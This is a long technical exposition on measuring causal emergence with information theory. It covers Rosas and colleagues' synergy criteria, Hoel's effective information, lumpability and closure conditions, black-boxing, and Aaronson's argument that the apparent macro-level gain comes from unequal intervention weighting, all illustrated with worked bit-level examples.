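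Rosas and colleagues distinguish two forms of emergence by what the feature predicts. In downward causation, V has this kind of unique information about the future of a particular part or group of k parts. In causal decoupling, V has unique information about its own future that no group of k or fewer parts holds, either at present or at that future time. Decoupling is "pure" if V also has no unique information about the future of any such group. They describe a purely decoupled feature as a "statistical ghost" that persists without influencing any individual part or being influenced by one.

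Their main theorem is that a system has an emergent feature of order k if and only if its parts have synergy of order k about its next state. Researchers can therefore look for emergence without first guessing the right feature. The amount of synergy also limits how much unique information any feature can have, so they call it the system's emergence capacity. This capacity is the sum of a downward-causation term and a decoupling term.

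The proof of the theorem uses the complete micro state as its feature (V = X), which counts as causally emergent if there is any synergy. Rosas and colleagues accept this, but add that X is usually a poor way to represent what has emerged, since it includes a lot of uninteresting detail and a good feature should be shorter. Their definition doesn't require V to be shorter, however. In Hoel's theory the macro level beats the micro level by leaving out detail, whereas here an "emergent" feature only has to combine the parts, even if it doesn't simplify them.

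### Three quantities that are easier to calculate

Estimating every term of the decomposition takes far more data than most experiments provide. For practical use, Rosas and his coauthors offer three quantities built from ordinary mutual information. For k = 1, with Xⱼ as the j-th part, they are

Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

Δ = maxⱼ [ I(V;Xⱼ′) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ′) ]

Γ = maxⱼ I(V;Xⱼ′).

Ψ (psi) is how well the feature predicts its own future, minus the sum of how well each part predicts that future separately. Δ (delta) is the same difference for the future of a single part, using the part for which the difference is largest. Γ (gamma) is the most that the feature predicts about the future of any single part. If Ψ is positive, there is causal emergence, and if Δ is positive, there is downward causation. If Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, there is causal decoupling.

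These conditions are sufficient because Ψ can only underestimate synergy. V cannot predict V′ better than the complete state X does, so replacing I(V;V′) with I(X;V′) can only raise the result. What then remains, after subtracting everything the parts predict separately, is no more than the synergy of the parts about V′. And V′ is only one aspect of the next state, so the synergy about the whole next state must be at least as large. (Strictly, this argument shows that the system has some emergent feature, while the proposition it supports says that V itself is emergent.)

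The conditions are not necessary, because the formula subtracts too much. If ten parts all hold the same information about V′, the formula subtracts that information ten times. A negative or zero Ψ is therefore inconclusive, as is a negative Δ.

### Two systems of two bits

Rosas's two parity systems are easy to check by hand with two elements. Suppose A and B are independent fair bits, and V is their XOR, which equals their parity.

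In one system, the next value of A is the XOR of the present A and B, and the next value of B is a coin flip. The states 00 and 11 then lead to 00 or 01, while 01 and 10 lead to 10 or 11. V predicts A′ perfectly, so I(V;A′) = 1 bit. Neither A nor B alone gives any information about A′, because the other bit is equally likely to flip the result or leave it unchanged. Δ is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so the system shows downward causation.

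In the other system, only the parity persists. The states 00 and 11 lead to 00 or 11 with equal probability, and 01 and 10 lead to 01 or 10 with equal probability. V predicts V′ perfectly, but neither bit alone helps predict it, so Ψ = 1 bit. Knowing the parity doesn't help predict A′ or B′ individually, so Γ = 0. The system therefore shows causal decoupling. If the parity persisted only 90% of the time, Ψ would drop to 0.53 bits.

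| Rule for the next state | Ψ | Δ | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ is the XOR of A and B, B′ is random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity persists, otherwise random | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for Ψ in the top row shows that the criterion can miss emergence. The random B′ makes the next parity random, so V does not predict its own future, although it predicts A′ perfectly. A third example from Rosas's group combines the two rules in one system, which shows both downward causation and decoupling.

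Hoel and Rosas use the term "causal emergence" for different things. By Hoel's 2013 measure, neither of these two-bit systems has causal emergence, because the micro level of each already has 1 bit of effective information and no grouping can improve on that.

### Beyond the parts one at a time

The obvious objection to calling the XOR system downward causation is that A and B *together* predict A′ perfectly, and the only mechanism is a wire from each bit into a logic gate. "Beyond the parts" means beyond each part taken separately.

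Mediano and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they say that no group of k or fewer parts has the information, "although bigger groups may". Raising k makes the test harder but does not remove the limit. The parity of ten random bits passes for every k up to 9, because any nine of the bits leave it completely uncertain. No feature of a ten-part system can pass at k = 10, because it would then be compared with the complete micro state.

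Some of the wording in the 2020 paper goes further. Rosas and colleagues describe an emergent feature as exerting "causal influence that is not mediated by any of the parts". In the XOR system, the influence runs through both parts and would stop if someone cut either wire. Elsewhere they are more careful, saying that their theory concerns predictive power, not whether the parts can explain the whole, and is therefore unrelated to the strong emergence that Chalmers discusses. Their result removes the apparent contradiction between supervenience and this kind of predictive power, but reductionists can accept it because they never claimed that the parts act one at a time.

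The result also depends on what counts as a part. Suppose we describe the XOR system using Z₁ = A XOR B and Z₂ = A. This loses no information, since A and B can be worked out from Z₁ and Z₂. But now Z₁ alone predicts A′, so the synergy becomes unique information. Mediano and coauthors regard this as "not a bug, but rather a feature", because a theory about wholes and parts should give different results for different parts. That is fair when the division is obvious, as with the birds in a flock, but less reassuring for brain recordings, where each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Rosas's group leaves open how mixing affects emergence capacity, and suggests that systems with some capacity under every reasonable division might have a stronger kind of emergence.

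A harder case for the theory is a system in which nothing happens. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and then left on a table. Their parity persists because neither coin changes. Neither coin alone gives any information about the parity, so Ψ = 1 bit. The parity gives no information about either coin alone, so Γ = 0. By the practical criteria, the parity is therefore causally decoupled from the coins.

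The shortcut formulas share this fault with the direct measure of synergy that Rosas and his coauthors propose for small systems. That measure looks for features that give no information about any individual part. They prove that, if a system's statistics do not change over time, any such feature that predicts its own future is emergent. The parity of the coins therefore counts as emergent, even though it lasts only because each coin's state does. In the two-bit system where only parity persists, there is at least a rule linking the bits, and a theory of emergence ought to distinguish these cases.

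### Three case studies

Rosas and colleagues tested their criteria on two computer models and one set of brain recordings. In each case they had to choose the macro feature in advance.

The first model was John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and on how many of its neighbours are on, yet the grid can contain "particles", patterns that hold together and may travel. Rosas's group ran 50,000 trials on grids of 15 by 15 cells. Each trial began with up to two particles (gliders or lightweight spaceships) on a collision course and ran for 1,000 steps, usually enough for the grid to settle. The macro feature was a list of the types of particle present, without their positions or orientations.

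This feature had 0.99 units of information about its own later value. Ψ was 0.58, so the information from the 225 cells, measured separately, added up to only about 0.41 units. Γ was 0.009, close to zero but not exactly zero, so the paper concludes only that the particles may be decoupled from the cells.

The Game of Life has no randomness, so the complete starting grid determines how every collision ends. A glider occupies five cells, so any one cell is a poor guide to whether a glider is present. The positive Ψ is a useful check that the measure responds to a familiar example of emergence, but a feature defined by patterns of cells was always likely to predict the outcome better than single cells.

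The flocking model comes from Craig Reynolds, whose simulated birds, or "boids", steer toward the centre of the flock, avoid their nearest neighbour and align with the boids around them. Rosas's group simulated ten boids in a square space whose opposite edges join up. They varied the strength of avoidance, kept the other two rules fixed, and averaged over 25 runs of 5,000 steps at each setting. They used the flock's centre of mass as the macro feature.

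Ψ was positive at intermediate levels of avoidance, where flocks form and break up, but not at either extreme. With strong avoidance, the boids scatter and their centre of mass becomes hard to predict. With weak avoidance, they circle a slowly moving centre. The centre's current position then predicts its future position very well, but so do the positions of the individual boids, and their separate contributions add up to more than the centre's.

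But a positive Ψ does not prove that the boids are interacting. Suppose ten particles move independently, and each one's position has a correlation of 0.9 with its own position a step earlier. If the positions are normally distributed, their average provides about 1.20 bits of information about its own next value. Each particle provides only 0.06 bits about the average's next value, or 0.61 bits summed over all ten. Ψ is therefore about 0.59 bits, even though the particles do not interact. In the flocking result, how Ψ changes with avoidance is more informative than the fact that it is sometimes positive.

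The third study used recordings from macaques reaching for objects. Electrodes on the surface of the left hemisphere recorded 64 channels of electrical activity (an electrocorticogram), while motion capture tracked the position of the right wrist. The researchers used 60% of the data to train a decoder to estimate the wrist's position from the 64 channels at a single moment, and took its output on the other 40% as the macro feature, V. They could not use the measured wrist position as V because the electrodes miss some of the relevant brain activity, so the position does not supervene on the recording.

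Over an interval of 8 milliseconds, Ψ was 1.275 and Γ was 0.049. Ψ stayed positive for intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds. As a control, the researchers retrained the decoder on wrist positions shuffled in time, so that it had nothing real to learn. Ψ was then significantly lower, which is evidence that the smoothness of the brain signals alone does not explain the result.

The study shows that information about the movement is spread over many channels, and that combining them predicts the decoded signal better than adding up what each channel predicts. But a decoder trained to combine 64 channels is almost designed to produce a signal with this property. The data are also observational, so they cannot show that the combined signal changes what any neuron does. Rosas and colleagues call the analysis a proof of concept, and wonder whether thoughts might have their own laws of interaction,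 as particles in the Game of Life do. The macaque data are not evidence for or against that idea, because they concern a single movement signal.

Others have since applied the approach to gene networks and machine learning. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), for example, adds together the downward-causation and decoupling terms in agents trained by reinforcement learning and reports that the total predicts the agents' final reward.

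### Why large systems look less emergent

Subtracting shared information repeatedly becomes a serious problem as systems grow. Suppose each of n parts holds two bits. One bit is the same in every part and never changes. The other is random, except that the parity of all n of these bits persists. Let V consist of the shared bit and the parity. V has 2 bits of information about its own future, and the shared bit gives each part 1 bit of information about V's future, so Ψ = 2 − n. With ten parts, Ψ is −8, even though the parity provides 1 bit of synergy regardless of n.

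Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, propose adding back what the formula wrongly removes. Information shared by all n parts should come off once but comes off n times, so their first correction is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information about V′ shared by all parts).

In the example, this gives 2 − n + (n − 1) = 1 bit, the correct answer. Further corrections account for information shared by n − 1 parts, then n − 2, and so on, but they require more and more computation.

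Sas and coauthors repeated the flocking simulations and also analyzed films of six schools of real fish, each with ten ayu (Japanese sweetfish). The macro feature was again the centre of mass. They had expected the schools to show emergence because the fish visibly move as a group, but the original formula gave a value close to zero.

| System | Original Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|
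| Boids, no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, intermediate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, high avoidance | 0.34 | almost unchanged |
| Schooling fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With all the corrections applied, the 2020 peak in Ψ at intermediate avoidance disappears. Ψ is now highest for the rigid flock with no avoidance and falls steadily as avoidance increases. Sas and colleagues want to see more simulations before drawing a firm conclusion. For the fish, Δ remained negative after correction, at −1.10. They take this to suggest no downward causation in the schools, but a negative Δ is inconclusive by their own criterion.

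The correction requires choosing a definition of redundancy, which the original formulas avoided. Sas's group chose minimum mutual information, which treats the smallest amount that any part predicts as information all the parts share. This can overestimate redundancy. The ten particles that don't interact share no information, but this definition assigns them 0.06 bits of shared information and raises Ψ from 0.59 to about 1.14 bits. The corrected estimator can therefore be too high when parts are only statistically similar, though the original can be far too low when parts are redundant.

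Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, avoid the problem by intervening to set all the parts independently and at random, as Hoel does at the micro level. The parts then share no information, so there is no redundancy and subtraction gives the synergy exactly. Their measure of downward causation on a part is the information that the complete state gives about the part's future, minus the sum of what each part gives separately. For the XOR rule this is 1 bit, which agrees with Δ.

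They can also identify where the synergy comes from. In a system of three bits where A′ = (A AND B) XOR C, there are 0.811 bits of downward causation on A. Of these, 0.311 come from B and C acting jointly on A, and the other 0.5 from A's own state combining with theirs. The "whole" in downward causation then looks much less mysterious, because it consists of particular parts acting in combination.

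Yang's group also measures synergy for the system as a whole, and this measure handles the two coins better. The coins' present state gives 2 bits of information about their next state, and each coin gives 1 bit, so the synergy is zero. In the two-bit system where only parity persists, the present state gives 1 bit of information and neither bit alone gives any, so the synergy is 1 bit. This measure differs from Ψ because Yang and colleagues compare predictions of the complete next state, while Ψ considers only the chosen feature.

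However, their method requires the system's transition probabilities, or a model that has learned them from data. It also gives equal weight to states that the system may never visit. For example, birds in a tight formation share information because they are in formation, and setting their positions independently would break up the flock before the measurement began. The 2020 paper criticized Hoel's measure on similar grounds.

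### Disagreements about redundancy

The choice of a definition of redundancy matters more because recent theorems make it unlikely that researchers will settle on the right one. Matthias and colleagues prove that a decomposition cannot combine three properties of ordinary mutual information: no amount is negative, relabelling the states changes nothing, and information follows a chain rule. Under the chain rule, information about two things equals the information about one plus the information about the other once the first is known. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) proves that, with three or more sources, non-negative terms are also incompatible with a similar chain rule for the sources.

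Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, think the problem is the scheme itself. They start from an earlier result about two random bits and their XOR. The three bits together contain 2 bits of information, because any two determine the third. But under some natural assumptions the decomposition produces three separate terms of 1 bit each. They then construct two systems that have identical terms but different totals, so no general rule can recover the total from the terms.

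None of this changes the value of Ψ, Δ or Γ, which use only ordinary mutual information. None of it refutes the 2020 theory either, because the theory requires synergy and unique information to be non-negative but does not require either of the chain rules. The theory works with any decomposition that meets its requirements, and Rosas and colleagues name minimum mutual information as one that does.

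But those requirements exclude one of the natural assumptions that Lyu and colleagues discuss, that two independent sources have no redundant information about their own joint state. For the coins on the table, Ψ is 1 bit, so the coins must have at least 1 bit of synergy about their joint future. Each coin alone gives 1 bit about that future and both together give 2 bits, so the equations for two sources make the redundancy equal to the synergy. The coins must therefore have at least 1 bit of redundant information, even though they are independent. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the step from a positive Ψ to synergy, and therefore the claim that a positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence.

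## What coarse-graining assumes

When a count of six replaces 210 different firing patterns, the count has to stand in for all of them. Hoel and Rosas both rely on this kind of substitution. It needs several assumptions, and they do not make all the same ones. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, also impose a condition that the 2020 theory lacks. The assumptions that matter most are these:

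1. The macro state is a function of the micro state.
2. The micro mechanism is fixed.
3. The micro states within a group have set weights.
4. The grouped dynamics are closed or nearly so, meaning that the macro state predicts its own future about as well as the micro state does.

| Assumption | Hoel | Rosas 2020 | Rosas 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function of the micro state | Yes | Yes, or a noisy reading of it | Yes, and it may use past states |
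| Fixed mechanism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Equal, set by the experimenter | The system's own frequencies | The system's own frequencies |
| Closure | Not part of the 2013 search, but a condition in the 2026 version | No | Yes |

The first assumption allows much more than averaging. In the 2020 theory, a macro feature can be any function of the micro state. One example is parity, which flips whenever one neuron out of ten changes, while the average moves by only a tenth. Hoel's 2013 rule is stricter because it requires a map to lose the identity of the elements it groups. But Hoel's later papers often treat a system as a list of states without saying what elements compose them, so every grouping and every function is a candidate.

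Fixing the mechanism means that the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step and that no grouping alters them. This is reasonable over short periods. A Hopfield network, a standard model of memory built from on/off neurons, stores patterns in the strengths of its connections. Those strengths stay constant while the network retrieves a pattern but change when it learns a new one. A macro model derived from the old strengths is then out of date, unless the modeller counts the strengths as part of the micro state. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's objection that a summary of the parts is not a whole depends partly on this assumption.

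The weights settle what it means to put a system into a macro state. Yang and colleagues write Hoel's averaging over the micro states in a group as a formula. If group z contains m micro states, then

P(z′ | do(z)) = (1/m) Σ P(z′ | do(x)),

where the sum runs over every micro state x in z. Rosas instead uses the system's own frequencies, under which *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) found no overall gain in EI, a result that feeds one of the main objections to Hoel. For predicting the next macro state, though, the weights make no difference if all the micro states in a group have the same chances of moving to each group. If they don't, the macro model can go badly wrong.

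### A macro model that goes wrong

Suppose that state 1 always stays at 1, while states 2 and 3 both move to 3. A macro model groups states 1 and 2 as A and treats state 3 as B. If states 1 and 2 have equal weight, the model gives a system in A a 0.5 chance of staying there at each step. It therefore predicts a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance that the system is still in A after two steps.

The true chance of being in A is 0.5 from the first step onward. Half of the trials start in state 1 and never leave. The other half start in state 2, move to state 3 at the first step and stay there.

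The macro model predicts the first step correctly but gets the second wrong, because it applies the equal weights again although every trial still in A is now in state 1. It also makes the system look random, even though every micro state has exactly one successor. Butterfield describes this as a failure of the micro and macro dynamics to "mesh", because the micro rule sends two states from the same group to different groups. He thinks such a failure need not be a problem or a mystery, and that redrawing the groups can sometimes fix it. Redrawing them works here, since the macro model predicts perfectly if state 1 has its own group and states 2 and 3 share another.

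A search for the highest EI would find that better grouping, which has 1 bit, compared with 0.92 for the micro level and 0.31 for the bad grouping. But a small change to the system makes the search pick a grouping that predicts poorly. If state 2 instead moves to state 1 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2, and the other two states behave as before, the micro level has 0.73 bits. Joining states 1 and 2 gives 0.76 bits, more than any other grouping, so it is the best description of the system by the 2013 standard.

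| Steps | First system, model | First system, true | Second system, model | Second system, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

In the second system, anything that starts in state 2 moves to state 1 or state 3 in one step, and states 1 and 3 never change. After that first step, nothing can leave A, but the macro model keeps predicting departures.

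Hoel has always allowed groups whose members behave differently. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, point out that the original search ignores the errors this can introduce. Dropping the size factor, as Hoel later did, does not help, because the second system's CP rises from 0.46 at the micro level to 0.76 for the same misleading grouping. The 2026 paper keeps the condition that a macro scale must reproduce the micro dynamics, which should exclude this grouping, but Jansma and Hoel's 2025 method has no such check.

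Someone who watched either system without intervening would never notice the fault. After the first step, the system is never in state 2, and it stays in whichever state it has reached. The fault appears only when an experimenter puts the system into state 2, as equal weighting requires.

### Lumpability

Mathematicians call a grouping lumpable if the macro states form a memoryless process of their own, one whose next state depends only on its present state. The strong form of the condition is easy to check. For any two micro states x and y in the same group, and for every group C,

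P(next state in C | x) = P(next state in C | y).

Micro states in the same group must have the same probability of reaching each group, but they may differ in which states they reach *inside* a group. For three states a, b and c, with a and b grouped together, this requires only that p(c|a) = p(c|b). The two sides are 0 and 1 in the first system above, and 0 and 0.2 in the second.

The Ehrenfest model of diffusion passes easily. It has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n, rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on *which* molecules are on the left. With 40 molecules, 41 macro states can therefore replace about a trillion micro states without any loss in predicting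 or controlling the number on the left.

Strong lumpability holds for all starting conditions, while weak lumpability holds only for some. Rosas and colleagues give an example in which states 1 and 3 each move to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each move to 3 or 4 with equal probability. States 1 and 2 form the first group, and states 3 and 4 form the second. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups is indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. Yet anyone who knows the micro state can predict the next group with certainty, because states 1 and 3 always lead to the first group and states 2 and 4 to the second. The coin-toss model therefore fails at the first step if the system starts in state 1.

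Grouping can also create memory in a system that had none. Suppose a and b each move to a, b or c with probability 1/3, while c moves to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put, and suppose we group b and c as B. Just after the system enters B from a, its chance of returning to a at the next step is about 0.22. If it stays in B, the chance drops to 0.15 and keeps falling toward 0.1, because the longer the system stays in B, the more likely it is to be in c. An accurate macro model must therefore include how long the system has been in B, so the macro level, which was meant to be simpler, needs more states than the micro level.

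### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, turn closure into a quantity that researchers can estimate from data. They call a macro process Y dynamically independent of the micro process X if, once Y's own past is known, the past of X does not help predict Y. The measure is transfer entropy:

T(X→Y) = H(Y′ | past of Y) − H(Y′ | past of Y and past of X).

Independence means that T(X→Y) = 0. In the coin-toss example, T(X→Y) is 1 bit, because the macro past leaves the next group completely uncertain and the micro state removes all of that uncertainty.

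The test for independence requires that the micro level add nothing to predictions of the macro level, while the test for supervenience requires the reverse. Every coarse-graining passes the supervenience test, but Barnett and Seth expect the vast majority to fail the independence test. The average position and total momentum of the stars in a galaxy pass both. Under Newton's laws, the future values of these quantities can be predicted perfectly from their present values, and knowing about individual stars does not help. An arbitrary grouping of the same stars would almost certainly lack this property.

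Transfer entropy between the levels stays the same under any relabelling that loses no information, so nobody has to decide what the parts are. This is an advantage over Rosas's 2020 theory, where redescribing the parts can turn synergy into unique information. But because X already fixes Y, the transfer entropy from macro to micro is always zero, which Barnett and Seth read as the absence of downward causation. The XOR system that has 1 bit of downward causation in the 2020 theory therefore has none by this measure. Anil Seth is an author of both papers, so this is less a dispute than a difference in what the micro side of the comparison contains, which is single parts in the 2020 theory and the whole micro state in transfer entropy.

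Perfect independence may be rare. Barnett and Seth expect linear models to have independent macro variables at every scale if the next state depends only on the present one. If the next state also depends on earlier ones, they expect none outside special cases. They therefore propose looking for the macro variables with the *least* dependence at each scale, and using the results together to describe the system. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) had already suggested a similar search, and noted that a set of macro variables can be more independent jointly than its members are individually.

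### Three kinds of closure

Rosas and colleagues build on this work with an analogy to software. When a computer runs the instruction c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on what individual electrons are doing. They ask when a natural system has a level like that, and define three conditions for a macro process Z computed from a micro process X.

*Informational closure* is a condition on prediction. The macro past predicts the macro future as well as the micro past does:

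I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

*Causal closure* compares two models that predict the future of the macro process. The first, an ε-machine, groups macro histories that give the same predictions. The second, a υ-machine, groups micro histories in the same way, so it can use every detail of the system. The macro level is causally closed if the two machines have matching states, meaning that micro details don't improve predictions of the macro future once the macro history is known. In the Ehrenfest model, both machines can make their predictions from just the number of molecules on the left.

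A macro level is *computationally closed* if its ε-machine is a coarse-graining of the micro level's ε-machine. Someone with a good theory of the micro level can then simplify that theory to get the macro theory, without starting again from macro data.

The first two conditions are equivalent. For a macro state computed from the present micro state alone, they also imply the third. The coin-toss example shows that the third does not imply the first two. A fair coin's ε-machine has only one state, because no history improves the prediction, and a one-state machine is trivially a coarse-graining of any other. The grouping is therefore computationally closed, even though it misses a full bit of information about its next step.

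The equivalence of causal and informational closure shows how little the word "causal" adds here, since both machines are predictive models. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that the result supports claims about interventions only if the description of X is complete, or if intervening leaves its transition probabilities intact. Otherwise, as with most brain recordings, the result identifies only the best available predictors.

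Closure is very useful where it holds. To forecast how many refugees will reach each camp, a modeller can sometimes simulate the camp totals and ignore the individuals without losing accuracy, using an amount of computation that depends mostly on the number of camps. One system can also have several closed levels. In a network of communities whose links depend only on community membership, a random walker's next community depends on its present community, not on the exact node it occupies. If some communities are the same size, the size of the next community depends only on the size of the present one. In the Hopfield network, the activity's similarity to each stored pattern is closed, so memory retrieval can be described without mentioning individual neurons.

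Closure lets the macro level predict only as well as the micro level, not better. A closed macro state can have less effective information than the micro level, and it need not contain any synergy. Rosas's 2020 theory does not require closure either. In the Game of Life study, for example, the macro feature listed the types of particle but not their positions. Since positions affect how a collision ends, that feature is unlikely to be closed, yet it passed the test for emergence.

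### Levels that are closed but empty

Some closed levels are closed for uninteresting reasons. If part of a system is pure noise, it is informationally closed because neither level can predict it. If a system contains two exact copies of one process, each copy counts as a separate closed level. Rosas and colleagues deal with both problems by comparing the machines. The noise has a one-state machine, so it computes nothing, and the two copies have the same machine, so they perform the same computation.

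They also apply this to parity in two cellular automata, rows of binary cells that all update by a simple rule. Under rule 150, each cell's next value is the XOR of itself and its two neighbours. The parity of the whole row never changes, so parity is a closed level that stores one bit. Rule 60 uses the XOR of each cell and only one neighbour, and the parity is always even. Parity is still a closed level, but it has only one possible value and computes nothing.

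This handles the rule 60 case well, but not the case of two coins left on a table. The coins' parity can be odd or even but never changes, and its two-state machine differs from the coins' four-state machine. By the 2024 criteria, parity is therefore a software-like level that stores one bit. This is correct as a description of storage, but it means that a feature still counts as emergent under the theory even if it persists only because nothing happens.

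Other researchers question treating closure as emergence. Seth told Quanta Magazine that a useful coarse-grained description does not by itself define an emergent phenomenon, and that one needs to say more about how the levels are related. The review *Emergence* (2025) says it is unclear what the three closures have to do with novelty, which is what many people mean by "emergence".

### Averages and black boxes

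*Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) argues that averaging is the wrong way to combine states for much of biology. A neuron contains many kinds of molecule in a highly specific arrangement, and averaging over them would blur the differences that make it work. Biologists usually treat a neuron as a black box, with inputs, an output and internal workings that affect other cells only through that output.

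Marshall and colleagues reserve "coarse-graining" for maps that depend only on the average of the elements. This definition, like Hoel's 2013 rule, excludes a map that sends 00 and 10 to "off" and 01 and 11 to "on". That map copies the state of the second element, so it is the simplest example of a black-box map. In a black box of five elements, the state of the box is the state of its output element at a chosen moment, regardless of the other four.

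A black box must meet four conditions. It must have at least one input, one output and two states that can be read from the output. Its internal elements must be hidden from other boxes, and they must contribute causally to the output. No element may belong to two boxes. To measure a box's effects, an experimenter sets the inputs to all their possible states equally often, lets the internal elements run undisturbed for several micro steps, and then reads the output.

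A black box keeps its output element, and its internal wiring still determines how inputs become outputs, whereas an average keeps no particular element. Averaging helps when similar elements are noisy or redundant, while black-boxing can reveal mechanisms that involve several boxes jointly and are not apparent at the micro level. Marshall and colleagues score this with integrated information (Φ), a measure of how far a system's causal structure depends on its parts working together. They found black-box descriptions with higher Φ than the micro level in simple circuits, and they also applied the method to a model of the cell cycle in fission yeast. Because Φ and EI are different quantities, these results do not show that the same descriptions would have higher EI than the micro level under Hoel's measure.

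Black-boxing drops the averaging but keeps the other assumptions. The box's state is still a function of the micro state at the moment of reading, and the wiring is still fixed. Closure is also still a problem. Suppose a neuron fires only after two inputs in a row. It is silent both before and after the first input, so its output alone doesn't determine whether the next input will make it fire. A longer time step that takes in both inputs can help, which is one reason Marshall and colleagues search over time scales as well as groupings.

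### What a usable coarse-graining must satisfy

Liu and Zhang set out the requirements in the language of category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the maps between them. They separate two maps that accounts of coarse-graining often run together. One takes micro states to macro states, and the other takes the micro rule of change to a macro rule. Nothing guarantees that the two fit. They fit if both routes to the future give the same answer:

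group(micro rule applied to x) = macro rule applied to group(x).

One can run the system and then summarize the result, or summarize the system first and then run the macro model. For a finite system with fixed transition probabilities, requiring both orders to give the same answer is the same as requiring lumpability. Liu and Zhang call the largest gap between the two answers the closure defect, and they accept a macro model as approximately closed if the defect is within a chosen tolerance.

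In the table's first system, the macro model gives A a 0.5 chance of staying in A, while the true chance is 1 from state 1 and 0 from state 2, so the defect is 0.5. If one tests only an equal mixture of states 1 and 2, the defect is zero, even though the model fails one step later. In the second system, the model gives a 0.9 chance and the true chances are 1 and 0.8. The defect is only 0.1, which many modellers might accept, but after ten steps the model predicts 0.35 when the true figure is 0.9. A small defect over one step is therefore weak evidence that a macro model will stay accurate over more steps.

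A small closure defect isn't enough either. If every micro state is put into one group, the macro model is perfectly closed but carries no information. Liu and Zhang argue that a usable coarse-graining must also allow the micro state to be recovered from the macro state with reasonable accuracy. *Neural Information Squeezer for Causal Emergence* (2022) accepts a coarse-graining only if a second function can reconstruct the micro state to within a set error.

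That second requirement rules out the empty summary but seems too strict as a general rule. If all 1,024 patterns of ten neurons are equally likely, the best guess at the pattern from the count alone will be right about 1% of the time. In the Ehrenfest model the best guess is far less accurate, even though the count is closed and is what a physicist would want to track. Reconstruction suits systems whose parts move together, such as a tight flock, but failing to recover the details is hardly a fault when the point of the macro state is that they do not matter.

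For Liu and Zhang, a coarse-graining must satisfy closure before it can be assessed for emergence. Emergence then requires that the coarse-graining improve some chosen property, such as EI, and do more than rename things. They also warn that the property has to mean the same thing at both levels. In one of their examples, a network of 450 nodes forms nine communities with few links between them. When each community becomes a single node, the share of possible links that exist rises from 0.02 to 0.75, although no links have been added. In another network of the same size, with its communities arranged in a ring, the share falls from 0.32 to 0.25. They say that without independent reasons for choosing the measure and the permitted groupings, applying the criterion risks merely restating that a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure.

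## The objection that the macro advantage comes from how interventions are weighted

In the four-state system, effective information rises from 0.811 bits at the micro level to 1 bit at the macro level, but the macro experiment also sets state 4 twice as often as the micro experiment. In 2017 the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that this difference in weighting explains the entire macro advantage.

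### Aaronson's objection

Aaronson uses a system of eight states, in which states 1 to 7 all move to state 1 and state 8 stays where it is. If all eight states are equally likely at the start, the system ends in state 1 seven times out of eight, and the initial state gives about 0.54 bits of information about the final one. If states 1 to 7 are grouped as A and state 8 as B, and A and B are equally likely at the start, the initial group gives 1 bit of information about the final one.

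Equal weights on the eight micro states imply weights of 7/8 on macro state A and 1/8 on macro state B. Hoel instead gives each macro state a weight of 1/2. Aaronson calls this a "normalization issue" and thinks that, for a fair comparison, the macro weights must be sums of the micro weights. With weights set that way, the data processing inequality rules out any gain at the macro level.

The proof is short. Let C and E be the present and next micro states, and let Z and Z′ be the groups they belong to. Since C fixes Z and E fixes Z′, the chain rule for mutual information gives

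I(C;E) = I(Z;Z′) + I(Z;E|Z′) + I(C;E|Z).

The second term on the right is the information the exact next state gives about the present group beyond what the next group gives. The third is the information the exact present state adds about the next state once the present group is known. Neither term can be negative, so the macro information I(Z;Z′) cannot exceed the micro information I(C;E). This holds for any weights, as long as they are the same at both levels.

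### Both levels on the same trials

Aaronson's post makes the general argument but does not calculate a matched case. The calculations below are not in the post and use only the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

Since Hoel's rule uses the states in a group equally often, the macro experiment sets states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with weights 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. Suppose a second observer watches the same trials and writes down the exact states:

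H(E) = 3 × (1/6) × log₂ 6 + (1/2) × log₂ 2 ≈ 1.792 bits

H(E|C) = (1/2) × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.792 bits

I(C;E) = 1 bit.

The result is exactly 1 bit, because H(E) is 1 + ½ log₂ 3 and H(E|C) is ½ log₂ 3. Matching the weights in the other direction, with 3/4 on the group and 1/4 on state 4, gives the macro level 0.811 bits.

| Trials | Micro information | Macro information |
|---|---|---|
| Each micro state equally often | 0.811 | 0.811 |
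| Each macro state equally often | 1 | 1 |

Hoel's gain of 0.189 bits comes from comparing the micro figure in the top row with the macro figure in the bottom row. The ring of six AND gates follows the same pattern. When its micro level is tested with the macro experiment's trials, the micro score rises from 2.43 bits to 3 bits, the same as the macro score.

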